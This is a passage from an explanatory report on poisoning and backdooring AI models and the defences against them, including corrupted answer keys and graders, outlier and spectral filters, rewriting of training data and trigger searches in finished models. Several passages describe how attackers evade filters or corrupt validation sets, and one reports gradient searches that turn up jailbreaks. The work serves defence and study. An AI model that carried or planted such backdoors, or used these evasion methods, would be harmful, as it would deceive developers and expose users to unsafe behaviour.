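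| Text search | Prefers documents with a particular link | 93.5% | 57 | 34 |
| Text generation | Adds a phishing link to summaries of reviews | 89.9% | 59 | 27 |
| Text generation | Gives children's poems an American theme | 83.0% | 59 | 39 |
| Speech | Sounds sleepy when naming one company | 98.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Images | Adds a brand's logo to pictures of boys | 96.9% | 6 | 4 |

Before poisoning, the models showed these behaviours in at most 18.5% of tests. The text models rose in the rankings because the researchers also trained them on the leaderboards' public test questions. Ten of the 15 fixed-test leaderboards they surveyed made their test data public.

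The speech leaderboard kept its reference recordings private, and the poisoned speech model fell five places. The image model was also trained without test data, yet it rose two places on a leaderboard the researchers had built. This suggests that a private test can stop a model from inflating its score but will not expose a poisoned model that started out good. An attacker can take a popular model, add a narrow behaviour and keep most of its original quality. Suri and colleagues did not measure whether a higher rank would bring more downloads, and they describe no real attack that used this method.

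### Answer keys

An attacker who can edit a test's answer key can change the results without changing the model or finding any voters. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and model A gets 82% right while model B gets 80%. An attacker who controls 30 answers in the key can move a score by up to 3 percentage points, enough to reverse A's 2-point lead. The effect depends heavily on which answers the attacker can change, as the table shows.

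| Answers the attacker changes | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 that both models got wrong, changed to B's answer | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| 11 that only A got right, changed to B's answer | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Up to 30 picked at random, changed to favour B wherever possible | At least 81.4% | About 80.6% |
| 30 picked at random, changed to answers neither model gave | About 79.5% | About 77.6% |

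The second row assumes that the models gave different wrong answers. In the third row, each change takes a mark from A and gives one to B, so 11 changes are enough. An attacker who can change only 30 randomly chosen answers in the key would probably fail, because B already has about 24 of them right and can gain on only about six. An attacker who sees both models' answers and can edit any part of the key is therefore far more dangerous than one who wrote 30 of the questions before either model took the test. Random errors in the key lower both scores but seldom change which model ranks higher.

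Someone who can read the answer key but not edit it can also distort a result. ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설* (The Paradox of AI Evaluation) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and did not at first disclose it. OpenAI could see the problems and answers, apart from a held-back set. Its o3 model scored 25.3% when no other model had reached 2%. The article calls the arrangement cheating, but access to the answers does not prove that OpenAI trained on them. The held-back set could be used to check this, because a model that had learned the answers should do much worse on problems OpenAI had never seen.

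### Automated graders

Many tests use a program or another language model to mark open-ended answers. An attacker who corrupts this grader can affect every question at once. In the example above, B gets 200 questions wrong, so a grader that accepts 15% of those answers adds 30 marks to B's score, the same 3-point gain as from the altered key. A poisoned reward model, like those that preferred harmful answers when a trigger was present, would make the same mistakes if it were used as a grader.

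Even unintentional grading errors can affect a leaderboard's results. Until October 2026, one of Arena's leaderboards for AI agents used simple rules to decide when an agent's command had failed. The rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors that other commands had hidden. Arena replaced the rules with a language model and changed how it calculated the score, and many models moved on the leaderboard. The new grader may well be more accurate, but the results now also depend on whoever supplies that language model.

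### One test set behind several decisions

The damage grows when a developer also uses the corrupted data to make decisions. Developers use a validation set to tune choices during development, such as how strict a filter for poisoned documents should be. Suppose the filter gives each document a suspicion score, and the developer sets the cut-off so that it wrongly flags at most 1% of 1,000 clean documents. An attacker slips in 30 poisoned documents labelled as clean, all of a kind that gets very high suspicion scores.

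The developer now has 1,030 supposedly clean documents and allows the filter to flag only ten of them. At least 20 of the 30 poisoned documents will therefore pass, as will roughly the same share of similar documents in the training data. If the training data contains 250 such documents, about 167 or more will get through a filter that might otherwise have caught nearly all of them. The developer will still measure a false-positive rate of 1%.

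Changing even fewer items can reverse a release decision. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it gives at most five harmful answers to 500 test prompts, and the model gives 20. An attacker who can change 15 of the grader's marks can make the model pass. A false pass can do more harm than a false leaderboard score, which misleads people comparing models, because it can expose every user to an unsafe model.

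Using the same set to tune a filter and to approve releases also removes the benefit of having two checks. If a filter catches 90% of poisoning attempts before training and a release test catches 90% of the rest, only 1% get past both. An attacker who controls the shared set can weaken both checks at once. Developers should therefore keep separate sets for tuning filters, choosing between models and approving releases, and store them so that one stolen password cannot open them all.

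### Protecting test data

Keeping a test private stops developers from training on it and makes it harder for outsiders to work out which answers to change. Suri and colleagues recommend publishing a small part to show developers the format, using a second part to detect entries that trained on the published questions, and keeping most of the test confidential, with access for trusted auditors. They have not tested this scheme, but some leaderboards already split their data similarly.

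Keeping an answer key secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it, so an insider's changes may last longer. When someone tests a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company receives the questions, so a private test becomes less private each time. Regularly replacing some of the questions limits this.

A developer can also use several tests, each written, stored and marked by a different organisation. Suppose model A leads model B by 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points on three such tests, and an attacker changes the last result so that B leads by 4 points. The average would then put B ahead by about 0.2 points, but the median, or middle result, would still put A ahead by 1.5. With three tests, one corrupted result cannot push the median outside the range of the other two. This protection disappears if all three organisations use the same grader or copied their questions from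 the same source.

Test makers can protect a finished test by signing each version. They compute a hash of the questions, answer key and grading program, then add a digital signature that outsiders can verify but cannot forge. Anyone who runs the test checks the signature first and records the version next to the score. Any later edit makes the check fail, but a false answer already in the key at signing goes undetected. The same method can confirm that a downloadable model is the one that earned the score. It works less well for a model on a company's own servers because outsiders cannot inspect the files, so Arena has to rely on a written promise.

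Someone who has not seen the answer key works out the answers to a random sample of the questions, and the developer investigates every difference from the key. This check can find errors that a signature would miss. The table gives the chance that a sample from the 1,000-question test includes at least one altered answer.

| Questions marked again | If 30 answers are false | If 11 answers are false |
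|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 69% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

When two models have close scores, checking the questions they answered differently is better than checking a random sample, because a false answer in the answer key changes the gap between the models only on those questions. If they differ on 250 questions, checking those 250 will find every false answer that affected their order, provided the checker makes no mistakes. For a release test, the developer should concentrate on the answers marked as safe, since an attacker would hide failures there.

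Votes are harder to re-check because honest people disagree. The MIT and IBM researchers' method partly solves this by finding the most influential votes among 50,000 in under three minutes on a laptop. A platform could then ask other people to judge the same comparisons. It should examine the account behind an odd vote rather than automatically delete the vote, because deleting every unpopular opinion would bias the ranking.

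### Why a test question deserves more protection than a training document

One answer in a 1,000-question key determines 0.1% of the score. One document in Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about one part in 3.9 billion, a share nearly four million times smaller. Reversing the order of two models in the example above also took fewer corrupted items (11 answers) than Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor (250 documents).

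A small test is also practical to check completely. If an expert needs 15 minutes per question, checking 1,000 answers takes 250 hours. Spending one minute on each document in Olmo 3's training mix would take about 32,000 people working for a year. A developer can reuse a checked test for many models, which reduces the checking time per decision, as long as the questions stay secret.

Spending more per test item does not mean that the test should get most of the total budget, because even a perfect answer key will not reveal a backdoor if no question contains the trigger. But developers can usually check every answer in the tests that decide a release, even when checking the training data would be too expensive.

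## Removing outliers before training

No developer can read billions of documents, so software has to do most of the checking. Many filters look for outliers, which are examples unlike the rest of the data. The reasoning is that poison must differ from clean data in some way, or it would barely change the model. Researchers first studied this idea on small classifiers, where they could measure how much damage poison could still do after filtering.

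### A limit on the damage

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied untargeted poisoning of classifiers that sort examples into two classes. Each example is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image or the count of every word in a review, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Their filter finds the centre of each class, which is the average of its points, and applies two rules. The first discards any point too far from the centre of its class. The second does the same, but measures distance only along the line joining the two centres.

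An attacker can still add points that obey both rules, but Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit on the harm these can do. It uses the loss, a measure of how wrong a model is about an example. For any model the learner could have chosen:

Average loss on clean data after poisoning ≤ L + ε × m

Here L is the chosen model's average loss on clean data, m is its largest loss on any point the filter allows, and ε is the number of poisoned points per clean point. The limit holds because training finds the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's total can't be higher than the chosen model's. If L is 0.04, m is 0.2 and the attacker adds 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, the limit is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 1 in these experiments, so no more than 10% of answers could be wrong. The researchers searched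 for the model that gave the lowest limit.

The limit is approximate. It assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter discards no clean points that matter. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which holds for these simple classifiers but not for neural networks.

The table gives results for three datasets. In some tests the filter used the true centres of the clean data, and in others it calculated the centres from all the data, including the poisoned data.

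| Data | Centres calculated from | Poisoned points per 100 clean | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Clean data | 30 | 1% | At most 4% (limit 7%) |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | All data | 30 | 1% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | Clean data | 30 | 1% | At most 4% (limit 10%) |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | All data | 30 | 1% | 22% |
| Film reviews | Clean data | 3 | 12% | 23% |

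When the filter calculates the class centres from all the data, the attacker can move them and change which points the filter allows. Suppose the two classes are the same size and every poisoned point carries the same label. With 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, the poison makes up 37.5% of that class and moves its centre 37.5% of the way towards the centre of the poisoned points. With 5 per 100, the centre moves only 9% of the way, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low error on both image datasets. A developer never knows the true centres, but can estimate them from a trusted set that the attacker cannot distort.

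The film reviews were vulnerable to poisoning even when the filter used the true centres. Each digit image had 784 pixels, whereas the reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. In a simplified case where every number varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean point would lie about 28 from its centre in the digit data (the square root of 784) and about 299 in the review data. The filter has to allow such distances to keep ordinary examples. Most of a clean review's distance comes from thousands of irrelevant words, but an attacker can make a poisoned review differ by as much in the few words that affect the verdict. The second rule helps little here, because the centres of the positive and negative reviews are close together.

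### Attackers who plan for the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, including ones based on a point's nearest neighbours and on its loss. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The filters stopped all the earlier attacks, which had been designed without considering filters, but attacks designed with the filters in mind succeeded against all five. With 3% poison, these attacks raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

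Outlier filters work for independent errors, such as readings from a faulty sensor, but an attacker can coordinate its poisoned points. Koh and colleagues found that regularisation, a standard way of limiting any one example's influence on the model, could make the attack more damaging because it left the model less able to fit the small poisoned part of the data separately from the rest.

These figures are for a very strong attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The classifiers were simple, and the poisoned reviews were only word counts, which might not correspond to any sentence a person would write. A human reader might have spotted them. Even so, a filter's success against attacks that ignore it is weak evidence that it would stop an attack designed to evade it.

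### Spectral signatures

A backdoor is harder to find in raw data because the trigger may be as small as one pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for it instead in a neural network's learned features, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. The trigger reliably predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it in these features. The method has five steps:

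1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, record the features of every example with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most, v.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction: score = ((features − average) · v)².
5. Discard the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

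They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs with ten labels. The attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures containing a trigger to the 5,000 clean ones under one label. In most runs, no more than one poisoned picture remained after the removal step. In the worst run 57 of the 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels found nothing.

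The developer has to guess how many pictures are poisoned, and the method discards one and a half times that number from every label. With a guess of 250, it discards 375 pictures from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the clean data.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the average features of the poisoned and clean examples are far enough apart. Their proof requires the squared distance between the two averages to be at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the examples under a label and σ is the largest standard deviation of either group's features in any direction. The table converts this condition into distances.

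| Poisoned share of the group | Gap that guarantees detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ |
| 250 of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents | About 9,600σ |

The required gap grows as ε shrinks because the poison adds only about ε times the squared gap to the variation in its direction. When ε is tiny, ordinary differences between clean examples are larger than this contribution, so the main direction of variation is unrelated to the poison. Detection may still work with a smaller gap, but it isn't guaranteed. The signal also disappears if the poisoned examples have much the same features as clean ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that distance-based filters share this weakness with spectral filters.

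Pretraining text has no labels, so a developer would have to group it some other way. Smaller groups can help. If 250 poisoned documents all came from one website with 5,000 pages, they would make up 5% of that site's pages, the same share as in some of the successful CIFAR-10 tests. Grouping by website would not help if each document came from a different site.

### Leaving out one source at a time

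Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, used provenance to judge groups of data rather than single examples. They group the data by origin, such as the device or account that supplied it. For each group, the developer trains one model on all the data and another on everything except that group, then compares their accuracy on a trusted set. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, the developer discards the group. Many poisoned examples together have a larger effect than one, and testing groups takes far fewer training runs than testing examples one by one.

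In the simulation, each device supplied 50 examples to a two-class classifier. Compromised devices sent only poisoned examples, and the rest sent only clean ones. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Devices compromised | No defence | Provenance test | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
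| 40% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |

The test helped considerably when the attack was serious, but with only 10% of devices compromised, it did slightly worse than no defence, presumably because it also discarded data from honest devices. It needed a fairly large trusted set. In another simulation with 1,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned, the test needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence and about 280 to remove nearly all the poison.

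A developer without a trusted set can use half of each group's data for training and half for testing. When judging a group, the developer must leave its data out of both halves, or the group's false examples will count in its favour. Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate this with 200 clean and 40 or fewer poisoned examples from one source. Removing the poison only from the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the developer would have kept the source. Removing it from the test data as well raised accuracy to 93%, which exposed the source.

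The test assumes that the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy. Like other accuracy tests, it misses a backdoor if the trusted set doesn't contain the trigger. It would have kept the poisoned data in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, for example, because the poisoned models did as well as a clean one on general benchmarks. The test could mislead even a developer who knew the trigger if two sources had planted the same backdoor and each supplied enough poison on its own, because removing either one would leave the backdoor in place.

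Compute is another obstacle for language models. Testing Olmo 3's six pretraining sources would take at least seven full training runs, and the groups would be too coarse to be useful. Leaving out Common Crawl would remove most of the data and probably make the model worse, however much poison Common Crawl contained. Testing individual websites would take far too many runs to be feasible. The method is more practical for fine-tuning, where training takes little compute and there may be only a few dozen suppliers.

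### Tests on language-model data

Filters work well on text that looks odd. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested an off-the-shelf quality classifier on poisoned examples made for pretraining, and the classifier rated all of them as low quality. The researchers had not tried to make the examples inconspicuous. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters, one based on word frequencies and the other using a language model as a judge. Each caught every example that contained a strange trigger word. The word-frequency filter wrongly flagged none of the clean examples, and the language model wrongly flagged 6%.

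The same filters caught only 0.1% to 5.8% of the poison that Draganov and colleagues had made themselves, even though some had a full description of the attack or a clean copy of the data to compare. This poison consisted of short, ordinary-looking answers that gave a model a preference for one of four targets, such as the United Kingdom, without mentioning the target. Draganov and colleagues also tried spectral signatures, using features from a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. After that filter, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite in 36% to 78% of answers, depending on the target. Removing a tenth of the data at random gave the same range.

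This was a hard test for any outlier filter because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for comparison. An attacker who controls only a few sources could not poison every example. In separate tests with mixed data, the attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. The result therefore matters most to a developer who buys a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier.

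A filter can also fail because it targets the wrong kind of anomaly. One common filter discards text with high perplexity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this filter on poisoned training data for three tasks, allowing at most 5% false positives. It caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two, which is worse than flagging examples at random. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text, with a median perplexity of 59 against 233 on one task. Discarding text with unusually low perplexity would have worked much better on two of the tasks, but a developer cannot know in advance which kind to discard.

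Discarding examples with a high loss during training has a similar weakness. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and discarded the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half the data at random would. They suspect that the poisoned examples had an ordinary loss because these examples trained the model to refuse requests, which it already knew how to do.

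Quality filters may keep poisoned text more often than clean text. Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier behind DCLM-baseline, a public training dataset, to text from Poison Fountain. It rated 42.6% of this text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages, probably because most of the poison reads like technical documentation. They also ran three published sets of poisoned data through the usual filters, and each set survived at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart. Language models were also unreliable at spotting Poison Fountain's errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between six models and the human checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92.

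The best recent results come from *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combines images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it averaged 98.4% recall with 5.4% false positives, and its recall never fell below 90%. The best older filter in the comparison averaged 46.9% recall with 23% false positives. However, those datasets came from known attacks. Koh and colleagues' results suggest caution until the filter is tested against an attack designed to evade it. The detectors that failed on crowdsourced contributions had also faced poison that read like normal text.

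### How much a filter has to catch

Even a good filter can miss enough poisoned documents for an attack to succeed, because an attack may need very few. Poisoned documents are also so rare that most of what the filter discards can be clean. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and uses a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The filter catches 900 poisoned documents and leaves 100. It also discards about one million clean ones, so only about one in 1,100 discarded documents is poisoned.

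Losing 1% of the clean documents would seldom matter in pretraining, where developers already discard most of what they collect. But checking a million flagged documents by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. In practice the developer has to delete flagged documents unread, and the losses may be concentrated in one kind of text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the FineWeb filters let through 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text but only 0.3% of real technical documentation.

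If 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor and the attacker plants N, the filter's recall has to exceed 1 − 250/N. A cautious developer might aim to leave no more than 100, because 100 were too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

| Documents planted | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 | Recall needed to leave at most 100 | Left by a filter with 90% recall |
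|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 75% | 90% | 100 |
| 2,500 | Over 90% | 96% | 250 |
| 10,000 | Over 97.5% | 99% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.75% | 99.9% | 10,000 |

These thresholds come from a simple backdoor that produced gibberish. If a behaviour takes more poison to plant, as the agents' command seemed to, a filter could prevent it with lower recall.

A filter with 90% recall forces an attacker to submit ten times as many documents, or 2,500 for 250 to survive. For the comment campaign that Graf and colleagues studied, it would raise the estimate from about 6,300 comments to about 63,000. That could stop someone who has to post by hand or pay for each account, but it would make little difference to the owner of a large website, who can publish another ten thousand pages at almost no cost.

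Average recall can also be misleading, because an attacker can choose the kind of poison that a filter catches least often. If TraceGuard's figures held for 10,000 planted documents, its average recall of 98.4% would leave 160 in the data, too few for the simple backdoor. At 90% recall, the lower end of its results, 1,000 would remain.

A second filter helps only if it catches documents the first one misses. Fluent false text tends to pass both perplexity filters and quality classifiers, so combining the two would add little. Checks on a document's accuracy or provenance would be more likely to catch what those filters miss.

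## Rewriting training data and searching finished models for triggers

Filtering fails when poisoned examples read like ordinary text. A developer can instead have a language model rewrite every example, which avoids having to choose which ones to discard and may remove a trigger that nobody has noticed. The developer can also train on the data as it is and then search the finished model for a trigger. Two studies from 2026 tested these approaches on backdoors planted during fine-tuning.

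### Rewriting with benign examples

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, gave the rewriting model harmless text to imitate. Their method, open-book rewriting, puts each training example through four steps:

1. A small model converts the example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Software uses these numbers to find the three most similar texts in a collection of benign examples.
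3. A language model receives the three texts, the training example and an instruction to rephrase it without any malicious content. The instruction states that an attacker has tampered with the example, whether or not this is true.
4. The new version replaces the original in the training data.

They tested the method against five known backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack success rate was the share of such requests that the model did not refuse. The table compares several defences. Its times cover rewriting, training and testing for one attack on Llama 3.1 8B.

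| Defence | Average success rate | Range across the four models | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 68.7% to 84.2% | 4.68 |
| Rewriting with benign examples | 30.7% | 16.5% to 44.6% | 6.48 |
| Rewriting without benign examples | 40.2% | 28.5% to 50.8% | 5.34 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 29.1% to 50.3% | 6.43 |
| CleanGen (acts while the model answers) | 49.0% | 14.7% to 65.5% | 33.67 |
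| Crow (changes the training method) | 68.6% | 63.2% to 76.1% | 9.15 |

CleanGen filters out words that a backdoor probably produced. It did slightly better than open-book rewriting on one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but it made every answer about 98 times slower. Rewriting added 38.5% to the total time, and the developer has to do it only once. At the same speed, one graphics card would need about 53 hours to rewrite 2.27 million examples, the number used to fine-tune the smaller Olmo 3 Think. Rewriting that model's actual examples would take much longer because they contain long chains of reasoning.

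Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that benign examples help. It compares the odds that the rewriting model is producing benign rather than malicious text:

odds with examples = r × odds without examples

Here r is the probability of the three retrieved texts under benign writing divided by their probability under malicious writing. If the odds of benign text are 3 to 1 without examples and r is 2, adding the examples raises the odds to 6 to 1 and the probability from 75% to 86%. The proof assumes that r is greater than 1 because the texts come from a benign collection, but it doesn't establish how much greater. The measured drop from 40.2% to 30.7% is therefore better evidence than the proof.

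That assumption makes the benign collection a trusted set. Halloran and Bhatt used UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and did not test the method with a corrupted version of it. The rewriting model also becomes a source for the entire training set. They used an open model modified so that it no longer refuses requests, presumably so that it would edit harmful text. If a developer downloads such a model from a stranger, it could add new poison to the data.

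Rewriting did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities. After fine-tuning on a rewritten version of LIMA, a clean instruction dataset, the four models' average scores on seven standard tests were between 0 and 2.4 points higher than after fine-tuning on the original. These tests would not show, however, whether rewriting had removed specialised material. A rewriting model told to treat every text as an attacker's work might well damage legitimate examples on subjects such as computer security or poisons.

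### What a success rate of 30.7% leaves

An attacker who can use the trigger repeatedly would still often succeed. If each request independently had a 30.7% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 84% of the time. But some of these successes may be unrelated to the backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt do not report how often a model fine-tuned only on clean data would have complied with the same requests.

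A training set that is half poison is also an extreme test. Suppose rewriting neutralises 90% of poisoned examples. An attacker who planted 400 would have 40 left, and one who planted 50 would have five. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to a similar backdoor gives a success rate of about 85% for 40 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 3% for five. Rewriting could therefore work much better against an attacker who controls only a small source than these results suggest.

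A second experiment gives some reason for doubt. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 examples, 2% of which trained the models to comply with harmful requests without any trigger. The models then complied with 69% of harmful test requests on average, up from 13% before fine-tuning. Open-book rewriting reduced this to 31%, while rewriting without benign examples reduced it only to 60%. So the attack's success rate after rewriting was no lower, even though the poison rate was much lower. But the researchers did not fine-tune a model on only the clean 98% of the data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 31% came from poison.

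Neither experiment used attacks designed to survive rewriting. Most of the backdoors relied on fixed words or phrases, which a rewriting model can easily drop. This happened to the triggers in the web pages that Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite. Draganov and colleagues tested poison that does not depend on particular words. After another model had paraphrased every answer in the training data, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's target as its favourite in 22% to 52% of its answers, compared with 36% to 78% after a random tenth of the data was removed. They used plain paraphrasing and a fully poisoned dataset, so open-book rewriting might do better. Until someone tests open-book rewriting against an attacker who expects it, 30.7% is best read as a result for older attacks on small models.

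### Searching a finished model

Developers cannot rewrite poisoned data if they downloaded the model or no longer have the data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and cannot be sure that the model contains a backdoor.

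The attacks planted four behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone and speaking badly of one named person. The triggers included a single common word, a phrase about the year, references to a politician and a style of slang. The trigger for the last behaviour was any discussion of the named person.

One standard way to look for a trigger is a gradient-based search. It starts with a few arbitrary tokens, uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements would make the feared behaviour more probable, and keeps the best ones. The three versions that Hughes and colleagues tried never recovered a trigger, but found jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A jailbreak meets the search's criterion as well as the trigger would, so the search can end without finding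 the trigger.

A simpler method, which ranked candidate triggers by attack success rate, did better. The researchers added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and tested each candidate in about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked first with a success rate of 97%. Some of the failures involved backdoors that the model had barely learned. The 70-billion-parameter model, for instance, never used the negative tone in more than 8% of its answers to prompts with a trigger.

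### How much the candidate list helps

A real defender could not add the trigger to the list. If the trigger is a single token and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 has only a 24% chance of containing it. The defender could instead test the whole vocabulary, which would take 15 million prompts rather than 3.6 million. But testing all ten billion possible pairs of tokens in the same way would take 1.5 trillion prompts. Assuming that the list contains the trigger therefore reduces the number of prompts about fourfold for single tokens, but searching for longer phrases would be impossible without that assumption.

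The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. A defender who didn't know that position would have to try at least the beginning and end of the prompt, and would still miss a trigger that is a style or a subject.

*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports the same contrast for another kind of backdoor. When the trigger was on a list of 192 candidates, it ranked first in every suspect model. A step-by-step search from random starting points never found it, because the score barely changed until a candidate already resembled the trigger. The paper therefore describes its method as a way to verify a suspected trigger, and that description also fits ToxScreen's ranking.

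Many backdoors respond to part of a trigger, which makes the search easier. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter model. In such a model, testing single tokens could reveal a longer trigger. Other models needed most of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of it.

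### False alarms and the weight analysis

A high success rate does not prove that a candidate is a planted trigger. Half of the harmless candidates made a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In two other cases, the trigger ranked only 23rd and 345th because other candidates worked better. A defender would still have reason to reject a model that almost any extra word can jailbreak, even without finding the trigger.

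To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues examined the weights. They first measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed in a direction associated with a behaviour such as refusal, and called this B. They then calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where x is the input and θ the parameters in the model's last few layers. M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of those parameters on B. Its largest possible effect, σ, is normally high when a model refuses a request. A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ falls. The test is the ratio

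ρ = σ with the candidate ÷ σ without it

If σ falls from 50 for a harmful request to 10 when the candidate is added, the ratio ρ is 0.2. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false alarms and kept nearly all the triggers.

This is promising, but Hughes and colleagues do not report exact error rates, and they use a cut-off of 0.80 in their results but give 0.70 in their description of the method. A defender would need to know that the same cut-off works on models outside the benchmark. The analysis also sorts only candidates that someone has already proposed.

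It did show that, in one model, a backdoor whose trigger was a set of references to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97% and ratios of 0.14 to 0.22. A defender could have discovered that backdoor without guessing the right politician.

Backdoors also changed scores by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such changes. But they measured each change against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data, and the defender in their scenario has no such model.

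None of the methods found every backdoor. The attack on a named person is especially hard to find, because a defender who does not suspect that person has no reason to ask about them. Hughes and colleagues also expect the most dangerous real triggers to depend on the model's situation, which a list of tokens cannot capture.

### Getting candidates from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid guessing by getting the model to output its poisoned training data. They give it only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and have it generate text 510 times under different settings. Backdoored models often produce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Software then collects the fragments that recur and adds each one to ordinary prompts. It looks for fragments that receive little attention as the model processes the rest of the prompt, yet make its answers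 more predictable and shift them away from its normal output. A final test checks the model's behaviour with the ten best candidates.

This scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The final test for insecure code used a program that looks for security flaws, so a defender needs some idea of what harm to measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several defences and notes that it works best on fixed responses.

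The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which can train a model on each example several times. A model trained just once on each of 250 poisoned documents, among billions of others, might not reproduce any of them, and nobody has tested the scanner on such a model.

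Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with a clean public one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most near the trigger.

They used this method to rank 518 groups of prompts for eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a trigger made of an unusual string, which few ordinary prompts resemble. The researchers also made sure the pool contained a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, but this is still an assumption, though a milder one than ToxScreen's.

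The table shows what each defence requires and what a developer can still do if it fails.

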